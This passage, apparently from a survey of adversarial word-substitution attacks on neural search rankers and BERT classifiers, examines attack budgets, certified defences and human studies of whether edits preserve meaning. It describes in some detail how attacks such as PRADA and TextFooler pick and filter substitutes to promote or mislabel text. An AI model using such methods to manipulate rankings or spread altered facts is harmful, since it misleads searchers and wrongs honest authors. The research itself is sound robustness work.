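Edit distance is the closest substitute for Hamming distance and a stricter test of a defence. A text within Hamming distance *R* of the original is also within edit distance *R*, because each changed position can be made with one substitution. A guarantee for edit distance *R* therefore also holds for Hamming distance *R*, but the reverse does not follow.

Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions gives the defence more texts to cover. If the attacker may use any of 30,000 words, one substitution gives about 600,000 versions of the passport passage. If the one edit may also be an insertion or deletion, the total rises to about 1.23 million. The gap widens as the budget grows. On a collection of news articles, Huang and colleagues compared their defence with an earlier one based on Hamming distance. The median guarantee covered six edits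 for both, but the median number of texts covered was about 3 × 10³⁴ for the earlier defence and at least 9 × 10³⁷ for theirs.

Researchers can also restrict the permitted operations. *RS-Del* (2023), which develops guarantees for sequence classifiers, gives the example of an attacker who can substitute and insert but not delete. If only substitution is permitted, edit distance becomes Hamming distance. Counting characters makes more sense for misspellings. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses the character-level edit distance, called Levenshtein distance, and notes that well-known text attacks limit it to keep their edits from being noticed. None of these distances measures how much the meaning changes when "six weeks" becomes "two weeks".

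**Limits per word.** Per-word limits restrict which replacements the attacker may use, which a limit on the number of changed words does not do. PRADA uses word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push other words apart. It accepts a replacement only if the cosine between the two words' vectors is at least 0.5, and it considers only a fixed number of the nearest words. CertDR uses a synonym list for each word and assumes that the relation is symmetric, so if "normally" is on the list for "usually", then "usually" is on the list for "normally". Such limits also reduce *s*, which makes the set of allowed documents smaller. But they apply to each word in isolation, so the list for "post" might include both "mail" and "job", even though only "mail" would make sense in the passport passage.

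A similarity threshold applies to the edited document as a whole. An encoder turns the original and edited texts into vectors, and the attacker must keep the cosine between them above a set value. Unlike Hamming distance, this works for insertions, deletions and rewritten sentences. However, the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words, and its effect depends on the encoder. Defenders also can't easily count the texts it allows, because they would have to run the encoder on each one to check.

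Most attackers combine several limits. For PRADA, Wu and colleagues set limits on the number of tokens it may change, the number of synonyms it may consider for each word, and the similarity of the whole document. The multi-granular attack combines a similarity condition with a budget of 25 words. Replacing a single word counts as 1, a phrase as 2 to 5, and a sentence as 6 to 10. The attacker could therefore change 25 separate words, or two sentences of ten words and one phrase of five. Because this method counts the words that the attacker manipulates, an insertion counts only for its own length, even though it shifts every word after it.

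### Budgets in published work

The budgets in these papers range from one word to the entire text.

| Attack or defence | Source | Texts | Maximum change | Average share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Wu and colleagues | MS MARCO documents | 50 tokens | 4.0% |
| PRADA | Wu and colleagues | MS MARCO passages | 20 tokens | 7.8% |
| One-word attacks | Karmakar and colleagues | TREC 2019 and 2020 passages | 1 word, inserted or substituted | 0.70–1.49% |
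| Demotion attack | Raval and Verma | MS MARCO and WikiQA passages | 1, 3 or 5 words | – |
| Gradient-based token attack | Wang and colleagues | ClueWeb09 documents, MS MARCO passages | 20 tokens, added or replaced | – |
| Multi-granular attack | Liu and colleagues | MS MARCO and ClueWeb09 documents | 25 words | – |
| Attacks in the tests of RobustMask | Liu and colleagues | TREC 2019 passages | 5% of the text | – |
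| Perturbation-invariant training | Liu and colleagues | MS MARCO passages | 20 words | – |
| CertDR, worst case | Wu and colleagues | MS MARCO documents and passages | every word, by a listed synonym (δ = 1) | – |

An attack can change far fewer words than its cap allows. Wu and colleagues compared PRADA with simpler attacks that replaced the full 50 words per document or 20 per passage, which came to 13.0% of the words in documents and 24.5% in passages. PRADA changed 4.0% and 7.8%, just under a third as many, or about 15 words per document and six per passage. It stays below its cap because it undoes every failed substitution.

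The 13.0% figure also depends on what counts as the document. Fifty words are only 4.4% of an average MS MARCO document. They would be 13.0% of a text of about 385 words, which is roughly what fits into BERT's 512 tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore probably calculated the percentage from the part of the document that the ranker reads. PRADA's changes would be a smaller share of the whole document.

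Karmakar and colleagues tested three one-word attacks against two rankers on two sets of queries. Each attack changes exactly one word, so the average share of words changed should be about the same on the same passages, but it was 1.49% for one attack and 0.81% for another. The averages probably count failed attacks as no change. Dividing each share by the attack's success rate gives between 1.6% and 1.9% in ten of the twelve cases, which is close to the 1.7% that one word makes up in an average passage. If so, an attack that fails more often will appear to change less text, even though it changes just as much when it succeeds.

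The same attack can also change very different amounts of text in different studies. When Karmakar and colleagues ran PRADA on their passages, with full access to the rankers, it changed between 3.55% and 13.83% of the words, depending on the ranker and the queries. In the study of the multi-granular attack, PRADA had a budget of 25 words on MS MARCO documents, half the budget in the original PRADA paper. Its success rates in these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

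CertDR's worst case has no limit on the number of changes. An attacker could replace all 20 words of the passport passage, as long as each new word was on the synonym list for the old one. Whether the passage still told readers how long a renewal takes would depend entirely on those lists. The CertDR paper states that "ideally" every allowed document has the same meaning for human judges. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption for RobustMask, whose definition has no synonym list.

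## What it means for an edit to preserve meaning

Neither CertDR nor RobustMask requires the documents within its budget to keep their meaning. Wu et al. and Liu et al. say only that these documents would "ideally" do so, which is an assumption about what the budget contains.

The assumption that every edit within the budget preserves meaning is false for RobustMask, whose budget allows changing "six weeks" to "two weeks". For CertDR, whether the assumption holds depends on the synonym lists. Wu and colleagues suggest building these from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. "Fast" and "slow" occur in similar contexts, so a list built this way could include an antonym.

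Researchers who study image classifiers make a similar assumption, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) examines what happens when it fails. One classifier of handwritten digits had been proven to keep its original, correct label for 87% of test images after any change within a set limit. The researchers altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The model often kept the original label, as the proof guaranteed, even though that label was no longer correct. It therefore agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that a program had altered and 12% of those that people had altered by hand.

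The same thing can happen in ranking. Suppose another page is identical to the passport passage except that it begins "Renewing a licence", and the ranker puts it outside the top ten for "passport renewal time". Changing "licence" to "passport" makes the page a good answer, but a guarantee against all one-word edits would still require it to stay outside the top ten. A ranker that scores each text separately gives identical texts the same score, so it could meet this guarantee only by keeping the original passport passage outside the top ten too.

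A better distance measure would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that one is hard to find. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input with the same label as the original is closer to it than any input with a different label. Constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Hamming distance is not aligned, since replacing "licence" with "passport" gives a distance of 1 and substituting two harmless synonyms gives a distance of 2. If the labels are relevance grades, an aligned distance would amount to a perfect judge of relevance.

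### Five properties of an edit

"Meaning-preserving" often stands for several properties at once. In the PRADA paper, Wu and colleagues ask for edits that are imperceptible to human judges, fluent and consistent with the original document, but their formal condition uses one similarity threshold for all three. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) treat preserving meaning, staying grammatical and avoiding suspicion as separate requirements. Their example is Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that Shakespeare didn't write it.

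An attack on a ranker involves five properties:

- **Same meaning:** a reader takes the document to say the same thing as before.
- **Same relevance:** a reader gives the document the same relevance to the query.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit adds no mistakes in grammar or spelling.
- **Naturalness:** the text reads as if a person had written it.
- **Going unnoticed:** a reader does not suspect that anything is wrong.

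The table applies them to the passport passage and the query "passport renewal time". The entries are informal judgments about invented edits, not answers from a panel of readers.

| Edit | Same meaning | Same relevance | Grammatical | Natural | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "usually" to "typically" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "six" to "seven" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "six" to "sixty" | no | perhaps | yes | yes | no |
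| "fast" to "slow" | no | yes | yes | no | perhaps |
| "post" to "column" | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| "passport" to "pasport" | yes | yes | no | yes | perhaps |
| "Renewing" to "Renewal" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| final "week" to "sennight" | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

"Column" is a synonym of "post" in the sense of an upright support, which is the wrong sense here. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives a similar example from a film review, where "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". It also discusses changes of word form, such as "Renewing" to "Renewal", which usually keep the meaning but break the grammar. "Sennight" is an old word for a week, so the passage stays correct but sounds odd. "Sixty" leaves the sentence fluent, but anyone who has renewed a passport will suspect a mistake.

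Whether an edit goes unnoticed depends on what the reader has to compare it with. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this in three ways with 378 people. Participants judged whether a computer had altered a text they saw alone. For other texts, they were told how many words had changed and tried to find them. They also saw original and altered versions together and judged whether the meaning was the same. Someone using a search engine normally sees only the edited page, so a change from "six" to "seven" is almost impossible to notice, though anyone could find it by comparing the page with the original.

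Some studies combine several properties in one rating. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for comparing two sentences. A 5 means that the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed, a 4 that the meaning is equal but some expressions are unnatural, and a 2 that some key information differs. On this scale "typically" would probably earn a 5, "Renewal" a 4 and "seven" a 2. An average rating of 4 could therefore come from edits that all sound slightly odd, or from a mix of perfect edits and edits that introduce false facts.

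The wording of the question also affects the answer. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because readers may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They ask instead whether the changes preserve the original meaning. Readers asked only about similarity might well accept a change from "six weeks" to "seven weeks".

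### Preserving meaning and preserving relevance

An edit that keeps a passage's meaning normally keeps its relevance too, but there are exceptions. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. Similarly, in search, the passport passage is a reasonable result for a person learning English who looks for "example sentence with usually", but it no longer is if an edit replaces "usually" with "typically".

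Changing a passage's meaning while keeping its relevance is easier. If an edit changes "six" to "seven", the passage still directly answers the query "passport renewal time", and a TREC assessor who did not know the true figure would probably still grade it 3. An attacker could therefore spread a false fact without changing the relevance label.

Relevance also depends on the query, while meaning does not. Changing "post" to "email" hardly affects the passage's relevance to "passport renewal time" but makes it less relevant to "renew passport by post". If an attack targeted 20 queries at once, someone would have to check relevance for each of them.

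Attackers want their edits to preserve meaning because their pages are meant to sell something or inform readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an altered text has little effect on people if it no longer conveys its message. A researcher who wants to show that the ranker made a mistake needs evidence about relevance instead. When Wu and colleagues tested PRADA's edits on people, they asked about grammar, whether the edits were noticeable and whether the text was consistent with the original, but not about relevance to the query.

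### From a changed rank to a model error

Studies of these attacks usually treat a successful attack as a failure of the ranker. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as making the model err, although an edit needs only a higher score to satisfy their formula. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) measures robustness by comparing the ranked lists before and after an attack, so any change of order counts against the model. The underlying argument is:

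1. The edit left the document's relevance to the query unchanged.
2. A correct ranker orders documents by relevance alone.
3. The document's rank changed.
4. Therefore, the ranker made an error.

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, support this reasoning with the cluster hypothesis, a long-standing idea in search research that closely related documents tend to be relevant to the same queries. Similar documents should therefore receive similar scores, and a small edit should not change the ranking much. The step from scores to ranking is weaker than the rest, because even a tiny change in score can reverse two documents that score 0.500 and 0.501. Goren and colleagues distinguish changes in score from changes in rank and define robustness separately for each. They left the effect of edits on relevance to future work.

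Even if the argument holds, it shows only that at least one of the two rankings was wrong, perhaps the original one. It also does not apply to an edit that raises the score without changing the rank.

### Edits that change relevance

Michel and colleagues, who studied machine translation, state that an edit exposes a weakness in a model only if it leaves the correct output unchanged. In ranking, an edit can fail this test by making a page more useful. If a page says "Renewing it usually takes six weeks by post" and never names the document, changing "it" to "a passport" helps the reader, and a good ranker should move the page up.

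Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, found evidence that promotion and relevance can rise together. They set promotion, content quality and faithfulness to the original as separate aims. Their program replaced one sentence of a short document with a sentence from a document that ranked higher for the same query. The documents came from competitions in which students wrote texts of up to 150 words and tried to rank first out of five. Crowd workers then judged quality and relevance separately, with five people for each document and the majority deciding. These are the results for 31 queries:

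| | Average rank out of 5 | Judged high quality | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents left unchanged | 3.25 | 100% | 82.3% |
| Documents edited by the program | 2.67 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Many of these promotions were probably correct, because the edits had made the documents relevant. The experiment shows that researchers can measure relevance directly instead of assuming that it stayed the same. It doesn't show that word substitutions improve relevance, because a whole sentence from a better-ranked page can add much more information than a synonym, and the ranker was an older kind that combines decision trees.

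Query words are a harder case. Search researchers have long used axioms, simple rules that a good scoring formula should follow. Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, list nine, including these:

- A document's score should rise as query words occur in it more often.
- Its score should rise as it contains words closer in meaning to the query.
- Exact query words should count at least as much as related words.

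If the attacker changes "cuts the wait" to "cuts the time" in the passport passage, the axioms imply that the passage should score higher, because "time" is in the query. By this standard, a ranker that promotes the passage is working as intended.

But the axioms describe what to infer from a page's words when nobody chose those words to influence the ranking. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, argue that the first rule fails when authors compete, because an extra query word may reflect the author's wish to rank higher and not the page's content. They add that adding a few query words need not lower a page's quality or turn it into spam. The page may then rise in the ranking without deserving to, even though it is as good as before.

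Neural rankers also don't reliably follow the axioms. Câmara and Hauff tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that it followed none of the nine, although it ranked documents 40% better than a traditional model. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) also found that scores did not consistently rise as researchers added more query words. So when a neural ranker promotes a page after such an edit, the reason may not be the one the axioms give.

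### Small changes that add up

Each substitution can seem harmless while the whole text drifts away from its original meaning. Here is the passport passage after seven substitutions, or 35% of its words:

> Renewing a passport often requires six weeks by mail. Paying for the quick office trims the queue to one week.

"Often" is slightly weaker than "usually", and "queue" is a fair replacement for "wait" in many sentences. But when "office" also replaces "service", the second sentence seems to describe a line of people at a counter. Checking each word against its synonym list would miss this change in meaning.

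Repeated substitutions at a single position can also cause drift. "Usually" is close to "often", "often" to "sometimes", and "sometimes" to "rarely", but "rarely" is nearly the opposite of "usually". The Hamming distance from the original remains 1 throughout. CertDR limits this drift by requiring the new word to be on the list for the original word, but it does not similarly limit the combined effect of changes at different positions.

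A simple calculation shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose that each substitution has a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* do so is

$$P(\text{all preserve meaning}) = 0.95^n$$

A high success rate for single words clearly does not carry over to whole documents. If each substitution independently had a 95% chance of preserving meaning, the chance that all of them did would be 74% for six substitutions, about the average for PRADA on passages, and 36% for 20, the most it allows. The 95% is an invented figure, and real substitutions are not independent, since a second change in the same sentence can make the first more confusing.

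In their 2020 study, Goren and colleagues saw a related decline in quality when their program edited documents repeatedly in live competitions on 15 queries. All the documents were judged high quality at the start, compared with 93% after one edit and 85% after two. Quality fell partly because the program sometimes added the same sentence twice. The share of relevant documents did not fall.

### Ties between equally relevant documents

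Commercial search engines consider things like page quality as well as relevance, so the claim that a correct ranker orders documents by relevance alone is too simple for them. Kurland and Tennenholtz mention variety among the results and fair exposure for different authors as further goals. The claim is more reasonable for a text ranker tested on its own, but relevance grades still don't determine most of the order.

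With 100 candidates and four grades, at least 25 documents must share a grade. The grades do not determine which of these should come first, and the usual TREC measure gives the same result whichever way round two documents of equal grade appear. When an edited document overtakes another, there are three possibilities:

- If the other document has a lower grade, the promotion corrects an error.
- If the grades are equal, the promotion neither corrects nor creates an error.
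- If the other document has a higher grade, the promotion creates an error.

In the invented list of six pages, edit C moved the passport passage from fifth place to third. Suppose the passage has grade 3, and the two pages it overtook have grades 3 and 1. The attack succeeded by every definition in use, yet it improved the ranking, because the passage now sits above the grade 1 page. If the edited page had been a grade 1 page about passport photos, overtaking the same two pages would have created one error, since it would now sit above a grade 3 page.

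A defender of the argument could reply that an ideal ranker would give equally relevant documents the same score and break ties by a fixed rule, such as by document ID. No relevance-preserving edit could then change a rank. This standard is coherent but much stricter than ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Kurland and Tennenholtz observe that a highly effective ranking can be unstable if its scores are close together, and that a ranking that never changes may be useless.

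Reordering equally relevant pages can still do harm, which is a reason to want a stable ranker. Goren and colleagues (2018) suggest that users may lose confidence in results that change quickly for no visible reason. The attacker also gains readers at the expense of authors whose pages are just as good.

### The query-center substitution

The one-word attacks by Karmakar and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell a model error from a correct promotion. One attack uses a "query center", a single word that represents the whole query, to replace the document word closest to it in meaning. The query center may or may not be one of the query's own words.

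Here are three words that might serve as the center of "passport renewal time". They are guesses for illustration, and each results in a different kind of edit:

| Center | Possible edit | Effect on the passport passage |
|---|---|---|
| "time" | "cuts the wait" becomes "cuts the time" | Same meaning, and still a full answer |
| "renewal" | "Renewing" becomes "Renewal" | Same meaning, but ungrammatical |
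| "visa" | "a passport" becomes "a visa" | Different meaning, and no longer an answer |

All three have a Hamming distance of 1. A ranker that promoted the "visa" version would clearly be wrong, but promoting the "time" version could be a reasonable response to a clearer match with the query. Karmakar and colleagues judged whether their edits kept the meaning by an encoder's similarity score, not by asking human readers, and they did not report how the edits affected relevance.

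They describe the edited document as "semantically natural yet better aligned with the query intent". Taken literally, this undermines the claim that the ranker made an error. If the document now serves the searcher's intent better, it is more relevant and may deserve a higher rank. If it only looks better aligned, the ranker has made an error, but showing this requires evidence that the document's relevance stayed the same.

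Adding one query word to a document rarely makes it answer the query. If the word "renewal" is added to a page about passport photos, the page still doesn't contain the time a renewal takes, so it would stay at grade 1 on the TREC scale. The same is probably true of most documents at ranks 11 to 100, so their relevance usually doesn't change enough to justify a large promotion.

This reply is convincing about relevance, but it doesn't show whether the promotions were errors. If a page that doesn't answer the query rises from rank 60 to 47, it may have overtaken only pages that don't answer it either. Karmakar and colleagues used the TREC queries, for which assessors have graded many passages, but they measured only how far a document rose and how much its score increased, not the grades of the documents it passed.

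A direct test would need human assessors to grade the original and edited documents without knowing which is which, and compare the edited document's grade with those of the documents it overtook. An attack would count as causing a model error only if the edited document overtook at least one document with a higher grade. The success rate would probably fall, because overtaking equally or less relevant documents would no longer count.

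Such errors might still be reasonable given only the words on the page. A ranker could do better by using information about how those words got there. *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) estimates relevance partly from past changes in a collection. Its most effective methods substantially outperformed leading methods that did not account for manipulation. Such a method could score two pages with identical text differently because one had only recently gained its query words.

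## Do substitutions preserve meaning in practice?

A word-substitution attack generates candidate replacements for a word and tries to reject those that would change the meaning. Both steps are automatic and unreliable. Most studies that asked human readers found that many of the edits had changed the meaning. These studies mainly concern attacks on text classifiers, but PRADA takes its candidates from one of the same sources and uses the same kinds of similarity score.

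### Where the candidates come from

WordNet, a database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. PWWS, an attack on classifiers, pools the sets for every sense of a word, so its candidates for replacing "post" in the passport passage would include words for jobs and upright supports as well as words for mail.

Other attacks look for a word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, which PRADA also uses. These vectors are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), considers the 50 nearest neighbours.

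Masked language models such as BERT are trained to fill in blanks, so an attack can hide a word and use the model's top predictions as substitutes. BERT-Attack considers the top 48. BAE, a similar attack, leaves the word visible and takes the alternatives the model ranks highest for that position. These substitutes usually fit the sentence, but they may not mean the same as the original word. For example, "fast", "slow" and "postal" all fit in "Paying for the ___ service".

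A more recent method gets candidate substitutes from a large language model. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) found that human raters and GPT-4 both judged the resulting texts clearly better than those from earlier attacks.

### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee checked the first three sources on news items that other researchers had altered to fool a BERT classifier. They began with 4,140 successful PWWS attacks, which had replaced 26,600 words. For each replaced word, a program guessed its sense in context, and Chiang and Lee looked up which sense the replacement belonged to. They found that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the guessed sense, 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

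In one example, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and a scientist analysed a poisoned politician's "lineage" instead of his "blood". Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful attacks in the dataset rather than selecting bad examples.

They then took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the same collection and generated 30 candidates for each word from the other two sources, using BERT in both ways. On average, the 30 candidates consisted of:

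| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best source of substitutes offered a synonym in the right sense for fewer than one word in four. In Chiang and Lee's examples, the substitutes classed as "other words" were mostly unrelated to the originals. In one news item, TextFooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

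Software and WordNet produced all of these counts, and no person rated the candidates. The program that guesses senses can be wrong. WordNet also divides senses finely, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense may still fit, and its synonym sets may omit some acceptable replacements. The true share of usable candidates is therefore probably higher than in the table. Chiang and Lee reply that being a WordNet synonym is a minimum requirement, because even a synonym for the right sense can sound wrong in a particular sentence.

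### What the filters let through

With so few good candidates, whether a substitution preserves meaning depends heavily on the filters. TextFooler and PRADA first require a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates synonyms with the right sense from five kinds of bad replacement. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing.

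| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter works well against antonyms because counter-fitting pushes them apart. It is much worse at telling whether "mail" or "column" is the right replacement for "post", because each word has a single vector for all its senses. The score below 0.5 means different forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold would therefore favour edits like "Renewing" to "Renewal", which are usually ungrammatical.

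The next filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between an encoder's vectors for the original and edited texts. TextFooler and BAE apply this filter to a window of seven words on either side of the change. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which most of these attacks use, by replacing one to ten words in each news item, with all replacements of the same kind.

Average cosine similarity to the original fell about as slowly with more antonym replacements as with more synonym replacements. Even when random common words were substituted, it stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at only about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Other encoders gave similar results, and comparing whole texts instead of windows raised the scores further.

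A short calculation helps explain this. To measure PRADA's similarity scores, Wu and colleagues used a fast version of the encoder that averages the vectors of a text's words and passes the average through further layers. If one of *M* words changes, the average moves by

$$\bar{v}' - \bar{v} = \frac{v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}}{M}$$

If every word vector has length 1, replacing one word in a text of *M* words moves the average vector by at most 2/*M*, whether the new word is a synonym, an antonym or nonsense. This limit is 0.1 for the 20-word passport passage and 0.005 for a 400-word document. The later layers can enlarge the difference, but they start from two almost identical inputs.

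A similarity score above 90% is weak evidence that a document kept its meaning. In PRADA's comparison tests, Wu and colleagues replaced the first 50 words of each document with random words. This changed 13.0% of the text, but the similarity score was still 90.9%. Replacing a similar share of the text with query terms gave 87.9%. PRADA itself changed 4.0% of the words and scored 95.2%.

Some attacks also run a grammar checker, but these checkers can miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which the open-source checker LanguageTool found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool then flagged only 0.97 errors per item. Dyrmishi and colleagues studied texts altered by nine attacks. LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of the texts, while human readers who saw the originals alongside said that 40.6% contained new ones.

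### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers where the similarity thresholds should be. On average, the workers agreed that an edit preserved meaning only when the cosine similarity was about 0.9 between words and 0.98 between texts. The team added these thresholds and the grammar checker LanguageTool to TextFooler, then repeated the attacks on BERT classifiers of film and business reviews.

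| Reviews | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word-similarity threshold made the most difference. When it was removed and the other new filters were kept, the attack's success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1% across five datasets. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on word pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.9. PRADA's minimum of 0.5 also admits such pairs.

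The sentence threshold is harder to apply to PRADA. Morris and colleagues set it at 0.98 using a BERT-based encoder, but PRADA's 95.2% comes from a different encoder applied to whole documents, so we can't conclude that PRADA narrowly missed it.

Some attacks still worked under the strict filters. In one review, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" switched the classifier's prediction from negative to positive, although the review is still clearly negative. But Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often relied on wrong verb forms that LanguageTool had missed, so its remaining success also overstates how well error-free substitutions work.

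The similarity scores do partly track human judgment. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared them with human ratings of 400 substitutions in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. People were much more likely to accept a substitution when either cosine was higher. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results, because a score can separate related words from unrelated ones without separating synonyms for the right sense from synonyms for the wrong one. Hauser and colleagues also point out that thresholds as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 reject some substitutions that people consider fine.

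### What readers thought of attacks on classifiers

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning and grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that two people took part in the human evaluation behind this claim, and that most other attacks had been tested on fewer than ten people.

In a larger check, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each text out of 5, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

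Later papers sometimes misquote the study by Morris and colleagues. Its abstract states that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors, which the researchers counted with LanguageTool. For meaning, they reported average ratings rather than a percentage of failures. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, give 38% as the share of edits that altered the meaning.

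Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge single substitutions from four attacks. For each attack, they showed 100 changes, each in a fragment of about 11 words, and asked workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the same four attacks and five others in a survey of 378 people, who read whole film or business reviews of up to 50 words.

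The table's single-swap column comes from Hauser and colleagues and gives the share with an average rating above 5, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The last three columns come from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Source of words | Minimum sentence similarity | Single swaps accepted | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers gave the right label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
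| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.878 | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word hidden | 0.2 | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | BERT, word visible | 0.936 | 3% | 1.70 | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Both studies ranked the attacks in the same order for meaning preservation, although they used different texts, questions and scales. BAE came last in both despite having the strictest sentence filter. Its edits were also the least suspicious of the four, so a language model can apparently produce text that reads well but has a different meaning. PRADA's source of substitute words is most similar to that of TextFooler, which preserved meaning best of the four by these ratings.

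PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, averaged 3.83 when Hauser and colleagues showed only the two words, almost the same as TextFooler. Its average dropped to 2.70 when they showed the surrounding text, as one would expect if many of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word.

The most striking claim from Hauser and colleagues is that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole texts to obtain this figure. The researchers calculated it from the ratings of single substitutions:

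$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, v^{\,i}$$

Here *v* is the share of single substitutions that people accepted, and *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that changed *i* words. With *v* at 24%, an attack is valid 24% of the time when it changes one word, 5.8% when it changes two, and 1.4% when it changes three.

The formula assumes that good substitutions are spread evenly across texts. If they were concentrated in certain texts, more attacks would be valid. In the extreme case, if 24% of the texts contained only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of valid attacks is instead too high, because readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. A text fails if a single substitution does, which is a strict standard for a long document.

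Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to judge whole texts. Across all nine attacks, participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.78% of the originals. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. When they saw both versions, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at an average of 2.11 out of 4, close to the answer "somehow".

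The gap between 71.86% and 2.11 shows that a text can keep its label while losing much of its meaning, as when a substitution changes which actor a positive review praises.

The attacks in this survey also changed more text than PRADA does. Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts with up to 40% of their words changed and sampled evenly across that range. More changes made readers more suspicious and lowered their ratings for preserved meaning, but did not measurably affect whether they gave the right label. PRADA's lighter edits should therefore raise less suspicion and get higher ratings for preserved meaning.

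### PRADA's three labellers

Wu and colleagues tested whether substitutions preserve meaning using 40 queries from MS MARCO. For each query, they took nine documents, each in three versions: the original, PRADA's edit, and a version stuffed with query terms. Three labellers rated the resulting 1,080 documents.

| | Grammar (1–5) | Judged unaltered | Consistent with the original (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
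| Original | 3.50 | 88% | – |
| PRADA | 3.23 | 85% | 1.37 |
| Stuffed with query terms | 1.69 | 6% | not compared here |

PRADA's altered documents were almost as inconspicuous as the originals. PRADA changed far less of the text than the attacks in the survey did, and the original web pages scored only 3.50 for grammar, so a clumsy word may not have stood out.

Meaning is another matter. The labellers gave a 2 if the edited document was completely consistent with the original, a 1 if it was partly so and they could still understand the original information, and a 0 if it was unrelated. Let *a* be the share of 2s and *b* the share of 1s. The average of 1.37 then means that

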